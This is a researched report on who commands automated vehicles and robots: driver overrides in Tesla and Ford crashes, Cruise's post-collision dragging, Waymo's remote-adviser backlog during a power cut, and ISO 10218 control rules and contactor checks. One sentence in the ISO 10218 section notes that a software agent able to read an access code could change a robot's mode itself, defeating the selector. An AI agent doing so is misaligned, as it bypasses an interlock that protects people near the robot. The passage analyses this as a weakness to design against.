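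In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* lists compensatory damages of $19.5 million to the woman's estate and $23.1 million to her boyfriend, plus $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

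Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, argues that ordinary drivers who are steering and accelerating would not expect the car to take control back. In September, the victims' side responded that the jury had heard enough evidence that Tesla misled the driver about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

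### Katy: the pedal at 100%

In another T-junction crash, on 19 June 2026, the driver pressed the accelerator much harder. A 2025 Tesla Model 3 went straight on where a residential street in Katy, Texas, ended, and hit a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report released in July, states that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more capable Level 2 system. Before the crash he overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%.

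| | Key Largo, 2019 | Katy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator position | No more than 20% | 100% |
| Speed | 62 mph, where cruise control was limited to 45 | More than 70 mph, where the speed limit was 30 |
| Automated steering after the override | Continued until 1.65 seconds before impact | Not published |
| Emergency braking | Did not activate | Not published |
| Duration of the override | At least 20 seconds, by Tesla's account | Not published |

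The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, according to *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (Condon, 2026). This is compatible with the NTSB's finding, because a driver can override a system without switching it off. According to Condon's headline, a human was steering the car, but the NTSB reported only the accelerator's position and did not identify who or what was steering. The investigators have not yet determined a probable cause.

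The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that the driver told police he had passed out, and that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". The searches might suggest a reason for pressing the pedal deliberately. The pedal data cannot show whether he did, because the sensor measures only how far the pedal moved, and the reading is the same whether a driver is impatient, means to brake or is unconscious.

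A contribution to Marquette Law School's *Yet Another Fatal "Autopilot" Crash* (2026) argues that full acceleration is active human control, not passive supervision. It treats three questions as secondary: whether the car detected the end of the road, whether emergency braking should have intervened, and whether the system should have cut the power once the car left the road. This ranking makes sense for assigning blame to a driver who acted deliberately, but the questions are central for a designer because the person in the house needed protection whatever the driver intended.

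The driver in a May 2025 crash in Ohio seems to have pressed the wrong pedal. He said he had tapped the brakes of his Ford F-150 pickup on a motorway exit and the truck had sped up instead. It hit a guardrail and rolled over. His wife, a Ford engineer, first told the company that he had tried to turn off BlueCruise because the truck was drifting out of its lane, but that it would not turn off. Ford later told regulators that the truck's data showed he had turned off cruise control and fully pressed the accelerator. Ford also said neither BlueCruise nor cruise control had been active in the last 20 seconds, as The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* reports. If Ford is right, this was a pedal error during or after a return to manual driving. Such errors also happen in cars without automation, and one crash can't show whether automation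 makes them more common.

### BlueCruise: three ways to brake, and none of them worked

Two crashes in early 2024 show the opposite problem, where the driver should have overridden the system but didn't. Both involved a Mustang Mach-E in hands-free BlueCruise mode at night. In San Antonio, Texas, the car hit a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E hit stationary vehicles at 72.4 mph in a 45 mph work zone, killing two drivers. Neither the system nor the driver braked or steered before either impact.

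In principle, each car had three ways to brake. One was cruise control, but Ford had designed it not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was traveling above 65 mph. Ford worried that the car would mistake signs and bridges for vehicles and brake without cause. Uber had a similar concern in Tempe. Ford's owner's manual did not specifically mention this limit on braking.

Emergency braking could in principle respond to stationary vehicles at any speed, but only if the camera and radar agreed with high confidence. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this kind to reach that confidence with a stationary target at high speed in the dark. The NTSB concluded that both crashes were probably beyond the capabilities of the cars' collision avoidance systems. The option to turn off emergency braking is a weakness of the design, but the investigators did not list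 it as a cause of either crash.

The driver was the remaining fallback. A camera watched the driver's eyes and triggered an alert after five continuous seconds of looking away, during which a car at 74.7 mph travels about 550 feet. A brief glance at the road reset the timer. In San Antonio, where the navigation screen probably distracted the driver, the system did not recognize repeated long glances away and short glances back as a pattern. It also could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, so the Philadelphia driver could have used her phone without triggering an alert.

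The NTSB determined that the probable cause of both crashes was the drivers' failure to respond, and that overreliance on the automation was a factor in each. In San Antonio, the system's inability to detect and respond to the stationary car contributed. The Philadelphia driver was also impaired by alcohol. The driver's speed contributed to that crash, as did Ford's integration of its speed management with BlueCruise, which allowed drivers to set cruise control up to 20 mph above the detected limit. At 45 mph, the collision avoidance systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the impact.

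NTSB investigators recommended that Ford require emergency braking to be on whenever BlueCruise is in use, tighten speed tolerances, and make driver monitoring add up short distractions. Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026). That reasonably answers whether a part broke, but the NTSB's criticism was that the parts left gaps between them even when they worked as Ford intended.

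BlueCruise has since become much more widely used. Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that drivers had covered a billion hands-free miles with it by autumn 2026. The current version is 1.4, while both crashed cars had version 1.0. Ford had reported 32 crashes since 2021 in which it suspected that its driving automation was engaged, three of them fatal. These figures do not give a reliable crash rate, because the crash reports also cover automation that is not hands-free and the NTSB found that manufacturers may not learn of every crash.

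### What drivers believed the car would do

Ford knew before launching BlueCruise that people misunderstood systems like it. The Wall Street Journal reviewed unredacted documents that Ford had given to regulators, including two studies of drivers on public roads.

In 2018 Ford had more than 40 people drive a Cadillac with Super Cruise, a hands-free system from its rival General Motors. One in four wrongly believed that if the automated steering failed and the car left its lane, the system would bring it back, when the driver actually had to do so. 80% did not notice the first signal to take over, a flashing green light, although they noticed later warnings. Both percentages are rough because the sample was small. If the drivers were typical of users, the 95% confidence interval for the share with the wrong belief about steering is about 13% to 41%.

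Ford tested its system on a California highway in 2019. More than half of the drivers did not press the correct button for adaptive cruise control, and 60% wrongly expected the car to return to its lane by itself. When Ford simulated an event that required drivers to take over, 10% did not respond to the first warnings. The newspaper gives no sample size, so the precision of these figures is unknown.

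Ford says it refined the dashboard graphics and messages before the launch, and that nearly 100% of people in its pre-launch tests understood the critical features after one drive. General Motors says the 2018 study does not reflect its current system. Both points are fair, but knowing how a system works in general is easier than knowing which of its functions are active at a given moment, particularly after the driver has overridden only one of them. The published results do not cover that situation. A useful test would have drivers press the accelerator with automated steering on and then ask them whether the car would still brake for a vehicle ahead.

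### UN Regulation 157 and the takeover request

UN Regulation 157 governs cars with more automation than these. It covers automated lane keeping, in which the car does all the driving on suitable motorways and the driver may look away until the car requests a takeover. Europe and Japan apply it, but the United States does not. The original version, which took effect in 2021, limited these systems to 60 km/h. Amendments that took effect in 2023 allow up to 130 km/h and automated lane changes.

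The regulation sets a separate rule for each control:

- **Steering** overrides the automated steering once it exceeds a threshold of force and duration. The manufacturer chooses the values, which must prevent accidental override and must take into account whether the driver appears attentive.
- **Braking** overrides the automated speed control if the driver brakes harder than the system does, or holds the car at a standstill.
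- **Accelerating** may override the speed control, but it must not stop the system from meeting the regulation's other requirements.

Pressing either pedal beyond a threshold also starts a takeover request, but this normally switches the system off only if the driver is also holding the steering wheel. This requirement prevents what happened in Key Largo, where the driver disabled a protection by pressing a pedal without taking over the whole task. The car may weaken or ignore any input that it detects is about to cause a collision. After the driver takes over, separate safety functions such as emergency braking must stay on.

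If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car must wait at least 10 seconds before it begins what the regulation calls a minimal risk manoeuvre. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². At 130 km/h it would travel about 360 metres during the wait and another 160 or so while stopping. It may begin the manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure. (Driverless cars need a similar manoeuvre but have nobody to ask first.)

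The car must also check that the driver is able to respond. It must have detected at least two kinds of sign, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls, within the past 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the warning has no effect for 15 seconds, it requests a takeover. In the slowest case, a car whose driver lost consciousness could travel for about 55 seconds, or some 2 km at 130 km/h, before it began to stop. The regulation requires the automated system to keep driving safely throughout.

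The 10-second wait also helps only if the system detects that it needs the driver and issues a takeover request. Condon reports that US regulators are investigating crashes in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving failed to alert drivers to take control in fog and other poor visibility.

In countries that apply UN regulations, systems that require constant supervision, like those from Ford and Tesla, fall under the newer UN Regulation 171. It has been in force since 2024 and leaves the driver responsible throughout. UN working groups have also drafted rules for automated driving systems of all kinds. These rely mainly on the manufacturer's safety case and on audits of how it manages safety, whereas Regulation 157 sets detailed requirements for a single function.

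### When a driver's foot should lose priority

Giving the driver immediate priority protects against faults the computer has not detected. If a car brakes on a motorway for an obstacle that isn't there, the driver has perhaps a second or two to accelerate before the vehicle behind reaches it. A system that first checked whether the driver was right would be relying on the same perception that had just failed. Drivers also need a rule they can remember under stress, and it is easy to remember that the pedals override the computer.

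Giving the driver priority also means that pressing the accelerator by mistake can override the protection meant for such mistakes. This is hard to justify when the car is heading towards a house at full throttle, because the driver would rarely have a good reason for that command. There could still be one, since the sensors could be wrong or the driver could be escaping something worse.

A car can limit one kind of command without taking full control. It could block acceleration towards an obstacle that two different sensors detect, while leaving the brakes and steering to the driver. UN Regulation 175, a recent rule on pedal errors, applies this idea to a stationary car whose driver floors the accelerator with an obstacle close ahead. The rule would not have covered the car in Katy, which was already moving fast. At speed, the sensors have to recognise the obstacle from much further away,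 and wrongly blocking a command does more harm.

Gentle, prolonged presses like the one in Key Largo call for a different remedy. A safer design would keep steering but restore the speed limit and the braking if a camera shows that the driver has looked away. It would need a better camera than the one in the Ford crashes. Switching off automated steering as soon as the driver touched the accelerator would make the division of work clear, but a driver reaching for a phone might then leave the road sooner. Under the safer design, the accelerator would count as a valid command only while the driver appears to be supervising its effects, much as Regulation 157 already adjusts its steering threshold.

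How far the accelerator should override automatic braking depends on how often drivers press it to correct the car's mistakes and how often they press it by mistake. None of the companies has published both figures. The NTSB has recommended that US regulators require partly automated cars to record when their systems are engaged, what alerts they give and what faults occur. If the cars also recorded the pedal position and whether emergency braking would have acted without the override, it would be possible to count both kinds of press.

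## Driverless cars that stop or call for remote help

A driverless car has nobody on board to answer a takeover request, so when something goes wrong it usually has to stop by itself. It must reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, in which it is stopped, stable and less likely to be in a crash than if it had continued its trip. A car parked at the kerb with its hazard lights flashing clearly qualifies. A stop in the middle of a junction may be the best a failing car can manage, but it can block an ambulance.

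Once a driverless car has stopped, a person or system has to decide whether it stays there. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. During a power cut there in December 2025, Waymo's cars stood in the road waiting for permission to move.

### Which channel has command

Cruise ranked faults on a five-level scale by how well the car could still drive, according to a technical report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the state's two robotaxi regulators. At levels 1 and 2, the car can finish its trip. At level 3, it pulls over and parks. At level 4, the main driving system has partly failed, and a secondary system slows the car gradually while steering it away from dangerous places such as junctions. At level 5, the main system has failed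 completely, and the car stops quickly in its own lane.

The scale also indicates which system steers, since the secondary system drives only after the main one has lost some of its functions. Cruise counted only "latched" failures, so a main computer that recovered briefly during a stop would probably not get the steering back. The public version of the technical report is heavily redacted and does not describe the arbiter that enforced this.

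Other robotaxis have similar layers, although the details differ between companies.

| Channel | What it can do | What prevents two from steering at once |
|---|---|---|
| Main computer | Drives the car | It keeps command until a fault removes it |
| Second computer | Brings the car to a stop | It takes command only when the main computer fails |
| Remote adviser | Answers the car's questions and gives guidance | The adviser sends no steering commands |
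| Remote driver, in some fleets | Steers and brakes over a network | An arbiter has to choose between the person and the computer |
| Person at the car, such as a firefighter | Drives it by hand | Autonomous driving is off |

Robotaxis usually also have duplicate brakes and steering motors, because a second computer can't stop a car whose only brakes have failed. These parts only carry out commands, so they create no conflict as long as one computer is in charge.

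Remote driving, unlike remote advice, is limited by the network connection. At 25 mph a car covers about 11 metres each second, so a half-second network delay means it travels more than 5 metres further before the operator's braking takes effect. If the connection drops, the car has to stop by itself. A remote driver can therefore replace the main computer in some situations, but can't be the last fallback.

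Waymo's remote staff answer questions from the car, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). They may still control whether it moves. When a car asks for confirmation at a junction, the request works like an interlock because only an adviser's reply can release the car. Only the car can steer, which prevents conflicting steering commands, but it stays stopped if nobody replies.

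### Cruise: a stop that lasted less than a tenth of a second

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a street against the signal in central San Francisco. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, used the car's data to reconstruct what happened next.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
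|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 21.7 mph; the Cruise car is travelling at 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins braking and steering right, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between its wheel speeds puts it in a degraded state, and it begins an immediate stop |
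| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

The Cruise car probably could not have avoided the first impact. It would have had to request braking by the moment the pedestrian landed, and Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But earlier braking might have made the impact less severe. The car had correctly tracked both the Nissan and the pedestrian. It had checked whether either would enter its path, but not whether they might collide with each other.

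The car could have avoided the dragging. After a collision, its software selected a response based on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed. The response to a frontal collision with a person was an emergency stop, while a side collision led to a less drastic response, pulling over in the outermost lane to get out of traffic. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors detected only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and the car pulled over.

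The car was already in the outermost lane and should not have needed to move. But the edge of that lane was mislabelled on its map, so the software did not accept its position as a stopping place. Exponent identified the misclassification of the collision as the root cause of the movement and the map error as a contributing factor. The car reached 7.7 mph while pulling over. One of its cameras showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and did not identify or track them.

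Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so nothing on Cruise's scale of faults required the car to stay still. As in Tempe, the system was working as built but misinterpreted the scene. The dragging ended only because it disturbed the rotation of one rear wheel, and the car treated the difference in wheel speeds as a malfunction. The software for recognising people had already failed, and it was luck that a check on the car's own condition stopped it.

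Cruise had remote staff in Arizona who monitored accidents. According to notes from interviews Cruise carried out afterwards, one of them saw and heard the bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. The law firm that investigated Cruise's conduct could not confirm these accounts. Even if they are accurate, the staff had very little time to understand the scene and send a command, because the second movement lasted only about seven seconds.

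Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the company says that an update to the collision detection software would have kept the car stationary in this crash. It estimated that the defect could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles by then. The chance of at least one such collision in that distance is about 39% at the higher rate and 5% at the lower one, so the crash is weak evidence for the higher rate. Over the 200 million miles that Waymo's cars have now driven, a defect like this would cause 2 to 20 such collisions on average, so a fault that never appears in a small fleet may appear every year in a large one.

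California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the crash, accusing the company of not disclosing the dragging. Cruise's staff had shown officials a video of the dragging, or tried to over poor internet connections, but had not described it aloud. The company later ceased operations.

Staying still after the collision would have protected this pedestrian, but it is not always safest, because a car may be on fire, on a railway crossing or in the path of fast traffic. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023) lists further injury or another crash as the risks of moving. A car could hold its position after any contact until a person has looked through its cameras and approved a move, though this works only if somebody answers quickly. Exponent's comparison with a human driver supports waiting, since an attentive driver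 would have found out what the car had hit before driving on.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a junction with dark signals as one where everyone stops and takes turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But cars sometimes sent a request for a remote adviser to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and too many of these requests came at once.

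Waymo (2026) gave the fullest account to the Public Utilities Commission in January. Signals began to fail around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited at junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most areas the next day.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They logged 1,593 "stoppage events", or about two per car. The commission defines these as stops of at least two minutes in which a car can't proceed without outside help. Some reports mistook the 1,593 stops for the number of stranded cars. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and crews had to fetch the remaining cars. Waymo points out that the count includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary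 traffic jams.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's fire, police and emergency departments, lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, another delayed crews on their way to a fire in Chinatown, and a third held up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, because a suspension prevents new trips but does not remove cars already stopped at junctions. The city believes its figures are too low because staff were busy with the emergency.

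Waymo's telephone line for emergency services was another fallback, and it also became overloaded. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually texted the locations of blocked streets to Waymo's chief executive, as Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) describes. The line had already failed in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls without an effective response and Waymo acted only after a text from the mayor.

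Accounts differ on whether the cars could reach the advisers. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* states that the cars lost contact with their base. Waymo's explanation to the commission mentions only the volume of requests. If both accounts are right, this was a common-cause failure, because the power cut both prompted the cars' requests and weakened the channel for answering them. The remedy depends on whether the cars lost contact, since extra advisers shorten a queue but can't help a car that has no connection.

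### Why the queue grew

At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo said that about 70 remote advisers supported its fleet of some 3,000 cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) took this as the number employed, while CBS News took it as the number on duty at any time. The calculation below uses the CBS reading, which is more favourable to Waymo. The other figures are invented, because Waymo has not published how often its cars request help or how long an answer takes.

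Suppose that each car normally sends one question an hour and that an adviser takes one minute to answer it. The fleet then sends 50 questions a minute, and the staff can answer 70. If the questions are independent, the number arriving in a minute typically varies by about 7 (the square root of 50). The spare capacity of 20 is well above that variation, so fewer than 1% of cars wait at all.

If 800 cars meet dark traffic signals and each asks one extra question within the same five minutes, questions arrive at 210 a minute, three times the rate at which staff can answer them. After five minutes about 700 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait ten minutes. Once the extra questions stop, staff can answer only 20 more questions a minute than arrive, so clearing the backlog takes another 35 minutes. A car in Phoenix with an unrelated question joins the same queue unless someone sorts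 the requests by urgency.

| Situation | Advisers on duty | Questions per minute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 70 | 50 | Almost no waiting |
| 800 cars each ask one extra question within five minutes | 70 | 210 | Waits of up to 10 minutes |
| The same | 140 | 210 | Waits of up to 2.5 minutes |
| 800 cars ask after every 4 minutes of driving | 70 | 237 at first | Waits settle at about 15 minutes |
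| 800 cars ask after every 40 minutes of driving | 70 | 57 | Almost no waiting |

The fourth row represents a long power cut more closely, because a car that receives an answer soon reaches another dark traffic light. The queue stops growing only because waiting cars send no new requests. By then, more than 600 of the 800 cars are stopped at any moment.

Doubling the staff helps with a single burst, but the extra advisers would have very little to do on an ordinary day. The last row shows that the original 70 advisers can cope if the cars ask a tenth as often. Staffing for scattered questions works only when the cars ask independently of each other. In a power cut, hundreds of cars ask the same question at once, although one answer could in principle serve them all.

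### What Waymo and the regulators did

Waymo staff can now mark a region as having a power cut, which gives the cars there more context, so they send fewer requests for help. The company also gets an alert when requests about traffic lights that have lost power rise suddenly. At the hearing, Waymo described extra training for the staff who answer the emergency line and a way of ranking problems by priority. According to a summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), the company declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity.

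Asking fewer questions also removes a human check. Waymo introduced the confirmations in its early days out of caution, and their value depends on how often advisers said no. The cars lose little by deciding alone if advisers almost always approved, but even one refusal in a hundred would matter for safety if it kept a car from driving into a bad situation. Waymo could settle the question by publishing the share of requests that its staff refused.

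A time limit would address the remaining cases, including lost connections. If a request went unanswered for perhaps 30 seconds, the car could pull over or take its turn at the junction. Waymo's account to the commission describes cars that wait until someone answers and mentions no such limit. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection and that the regulators' requirement for one was part of the problem. A time limit works best if the car asks before it enters the junction, since a car already in the middle may have nowhere to pull over. The limit must not apply after a collision like Cruise's, because the danger then is that the car moves without approval.

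Both state regulators began looking into the power cut within days. The Department of Motor Vehicles told reporters that it was drafting rules to ensure that remote drivers are safe, accountable and responsive. The Public Utilities Commission asked the companies detailed questions, and Waymo replied that the event raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's new rules needed to address. San Francisco disagreed and asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with fleet size, joint exercises to test them, and disclosure of where cars stop and for how long.

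A state law passed in 2024 requires companies to provide, by 1 July 2026, a telephone line on which emergency workers reach a person within 30 seconds. Such a line would have shortened the 53-minute call, but it doesn't guarantee whoever answers can move the car. San Francisco's firefighters told the hearing that remote staff sometimes can't, so crews have to move it themselves. City records show at least four such incidents during the power cut, while Waymo knew of two.

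### Other stoppages in 2026

Waymo's cars have caused similar trouble since then, on a smaller scale. On 1 March, one blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. On 4 July, about a dozen got stuck in San Francisco among crowds and unexpected road closures after a fireworks display. KQED reported that the mayor later called for tighter state rules. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports that some cars were stopped for so long that their batteries ran out, and that roadside crews and tow trucks had to clear them. A stopped car still uses power for its computers and sensors, so it can't wait indefinitely for help, and it can't follow an adviser's instructions to move once its battery is flat.

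Stopped robotaxis can also block each other. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that this happened during the December power cut, so clearing a street might mean moving the cars in a particular order. Remote help that handles each car separately is poorly suited to this, because an adviser can approve one car's request to proceed while it is still stuck behind another car waiting for an answer.

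Waymo has also stopped cars deliberately. After a car encountered a flooded road in San Antonio, the company recalled its software and temporarily suspended service. It also paused motorway rides across the United States while it updated the software for construction zones. Withdrawing the whole fleet makes sense when every car runs the same software and may have the same fault. It works best for cars that can still drive home or park, so Waymo's suspension at 5:55 p.m. on the day of the power cut came too late for the cars already waiting at junctions.

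## Industrial and humanoid robots: one control source at a time

A factory robot bolted to the floor of a fenced cell can usually stop in any position without causing trouble, whereas a stopped robotaxi can block an ambulance. When the factory robot's power goes off, brakes in its joints hold the arm up. The greater danger is that it moves while someone is inside the fence, so safety rules for industrial robots concentrate on who may start the robot and on making sure that people nearby can stop it.

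### The rule in ISO 10218

ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for these robots. A new edition appeared in February 2025, with one part on the robot and another on the finished installation, including its fences, tools and other machines. European countries must withdraw conflicting national standards by March 2027, according to the British edition, BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025).

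An industrial robot has at least two modes. In manual mode a person moves it slowly to teach it positions, and in automatic mode it runs its program. *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary by the American standards institute ANSI, describes a selector that locks in each position, like a key switch. Each position should "exclusively allow one control or operating mode". (The summary closely resembles the 2011 edition, so the current standard's wording may differ.) An access code can replace the key, but a code is easier to copy. A software agent that could read the code might change the mode itself, defeating the selector as a duplicate key defeats a trapped-key interlock.

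A robot may have several control stations, and the selector does not determine which of them may move it. A station may be a fixed panel, a pendant (a technician's hand-held unit) or a computer elsewhere in the factory. Under local control, someone at the robot has command, and remote stations must not be able to start it. *Updates to ISO 10218-2 & -2:2011* (Nelson Shea, 2022) describes the final draft of this rule, which accepts only one source of control at a time when a robot or its cell is under local control. *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots*, an article by the German occupational safety body KAN, describes the draft rule as allowing only one active control station at a time, including stations for remote access. The published edition keeps clauses on local control, remote control and a "single point of control".

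The rule restricts commands that move the robot but not commands that stop it, so an emergency stop button works whichever station has control. Uber's interlock in Tempe, by contrast, also blocked Volvo's emergency braking.

This may explain why the draft set such a low reliability requirement for the equipment that enforces the rule. Safety engineers grade such equipment by performance level, from *a* (the least reliable) to *e*. Level *a* allows up to one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours of operation, while level *d* allows fewer than one in a million hours. According to Nelson Shea, the draft required only level *a* for the single point of control, but level *d* for the protective stop, which halts the robot when, for example, someone opens a gate. If enforcement fails and two stations command the robot, the stops should still protect people.

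### A technician in the cell and a command from the network

Suppose a technician is inside a cell, using the pendant to teach the robot a new position. A learned planner on the factory network, which picks out parts from camera images, commands the robot to fetch one. Several layers should reject the command or limit its effect.

| Layer | Effect on the planner's command | Performance level in the draft |
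|---|---|---|
| Cell controller | Blocks network commands while the cell is in local control | Probably *a* |
| Robot's single point of control | Accepts motion commands only from the pendant | *a* |
| Manual mode | Refuses to run automatic programs | *d*, for activating the mode |
| Enabling button on the pendant | Prevents all movement unless the technician holds it halfway down | *d* |
| Speed monitoring | Stops the robot if it moves faster than the manual limit | *d* |

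The enabling button has three positions so that the robot stops whether a frightened person lets go or clenches, as either may happen. The button protects the technician less well when she is holding it halfway down to move the arm herself, because it then permits movement from any source. If the planner's command has passed the first three layers, the arm moves, and only the speed limit gives her time to react. In the half second she might need to release the button, the arm would travel about 12 cm at the usual manual limit of 250 mm per second, compared with a metre at 2 m per second.

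An outside program can also direct a robot while the pendant is in control. ROS's *Operation modes*, which documents open-source software for driving robots made by Universal Robots, describes two control modes on newer models. In remote control, the pendant is locked and cannot start motion. In local control, the pendant is the single point of control, but a person can still press "play" on a program that fetches its instructions from an outside computer, which then determines how the robot moves. A technician who presses "play" from inside the cell could therefore let the planner move the robot without breaking the rule.

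If someone then presses any motion button on the pendant, the outside program stops and cannot send commands until someone restarts it. This latching is safer than a pause because, after a pause, the planner might carry out a movement it had calculated before the technician moved a clamp into the robot's path.

Locking the pendant can also delay a rescue. If the arm pins someone's hand while the robot is in remote control, a colleague can press the emergency stop but must change the mode before using the pendant to back the arm away. People nearby can also free the hand by moving the arm without drive power, if they know how. Both parts of ISO 10218 have clauses on moving a robot this way.

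### Two contactors and a refused reset

The stop circuit has to work even if all the software has failed. Many newer robots cut the motor current electronically, but the logic is easiest to see in the older design, which uses contactors.

The emergency stop button has two contacts, each in its own circuit, or channel. Pressing the button opens both channels, and so does cutting their wires. A safety relay checks that the two channels are in the same state and powers the coils of two contactors, K1 and K2. Their main contacts are in series between the supply and the motors, so either contactor can stop the robot by opening.

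Each contactor also has a small linked contact. A rigid bar joins it to the main contacts, so it can close only when they are open and stays open if one of them welds shut. The signal from the reset button has to pass through the linked contacts of both K1 and K2, so the reset works only if both contactors have opened.

The table follows a weld in K1, with and without this check.

| Event | Without linked contacts | With linked contacts |
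|---|---|---|
| K1 welds while the robot is running | Nothing visible happens | Nothing visible happens |
| Someone presses the stop button | K2 opens and the robot stops | K2 opens and the robot stops |
| Someone presses reset | The robot can run again, with only K2 to stop it | The reset fails until someone replaces K1 |
| K2 welds later | Nothing visible happens | The robot is already out of service |
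| Someone presses the stop button again | The robot keeps moving | |

Linked contacts reveal a weld only when the contactors are supposed to be open. If K1 welds and then K2 welds before anyone stops the robot, the reset circuit has had no opportunity to block a restart, and the stop button no longer works. A robot that runs for weeks without stopping therefore needs scheduled test stops, even though each one interrupts production.

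Category 3, the standard's usual design for a level *d* function, allows this weakness. A Category 3 system must survive any single fault, but a build-up of undetected faults may defeat it. Nelson Shea describes an alternative in the draft, which is a dangerous failure rate below 4.43 in 10 million per hour. That limit equals about one failure in 260 years of continuous running, and she notes that a single channel can hardly achieve it.

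To illustrate the value of the check with invented figures, suppose each contactor has a 1 in 10 million chance of welding each time it operates. If the robot stops and restarts 100 times a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years, each contactor operates 500,000 times and has about a 5% chance of welding at some point.

| Arrangement | Chance that the robot fails to stop at some point in 20 years |
|---|---|
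| One contactor | 1 in 20 |
| Two contactors, unmonitored, independent | 1 in 420 |
| Two contactors, monitored, independent | 1 in 200 million |
| Two contactors, monitored, 2% of welds affect both | 1 in 1,000 |

The last row is the realistic one, because the two contactors are in series. A surge from a short circuit in the motor cable passes through both and can weld both at once. A fuse that cuts off the surge quickly would improve safety more than a third contactor in the same line.

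After a successful reset, a robot should start only when it receives a separate command. In June 2016, four workers at a car-parts factory in Alabama entered a robot station to clear a fault. The robot restarted and fatally crushed one of them, a 20-year-old woman. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, cited the company for failing to prevent machinery from starting during such work. The standard remedy is for each person who enters to put a personal padlock on the power switch. No person, planner or pendant can then restore power until the last person has come out and removed their padlock.

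### How physical causes defeat the hardware

Most of the cases below come from cars, aircraft and other machines with conventional controls. They show how each cause works, but not how often it affects robots.

Contacts weld when a large current melts their surfaces, often as they bounce on closing. In 2022 Ford recalled about 49,000 Mustang Mach-Es because fast charging and repeated hard acceleration could overheat the battery's contactors, which might then stay open or weld shut. If a contactor opened while the car was moving, the car would lose drive power. If one welded shut, the car would not start the next time, much as a robot's reset circuit prevents a restart after a weld.

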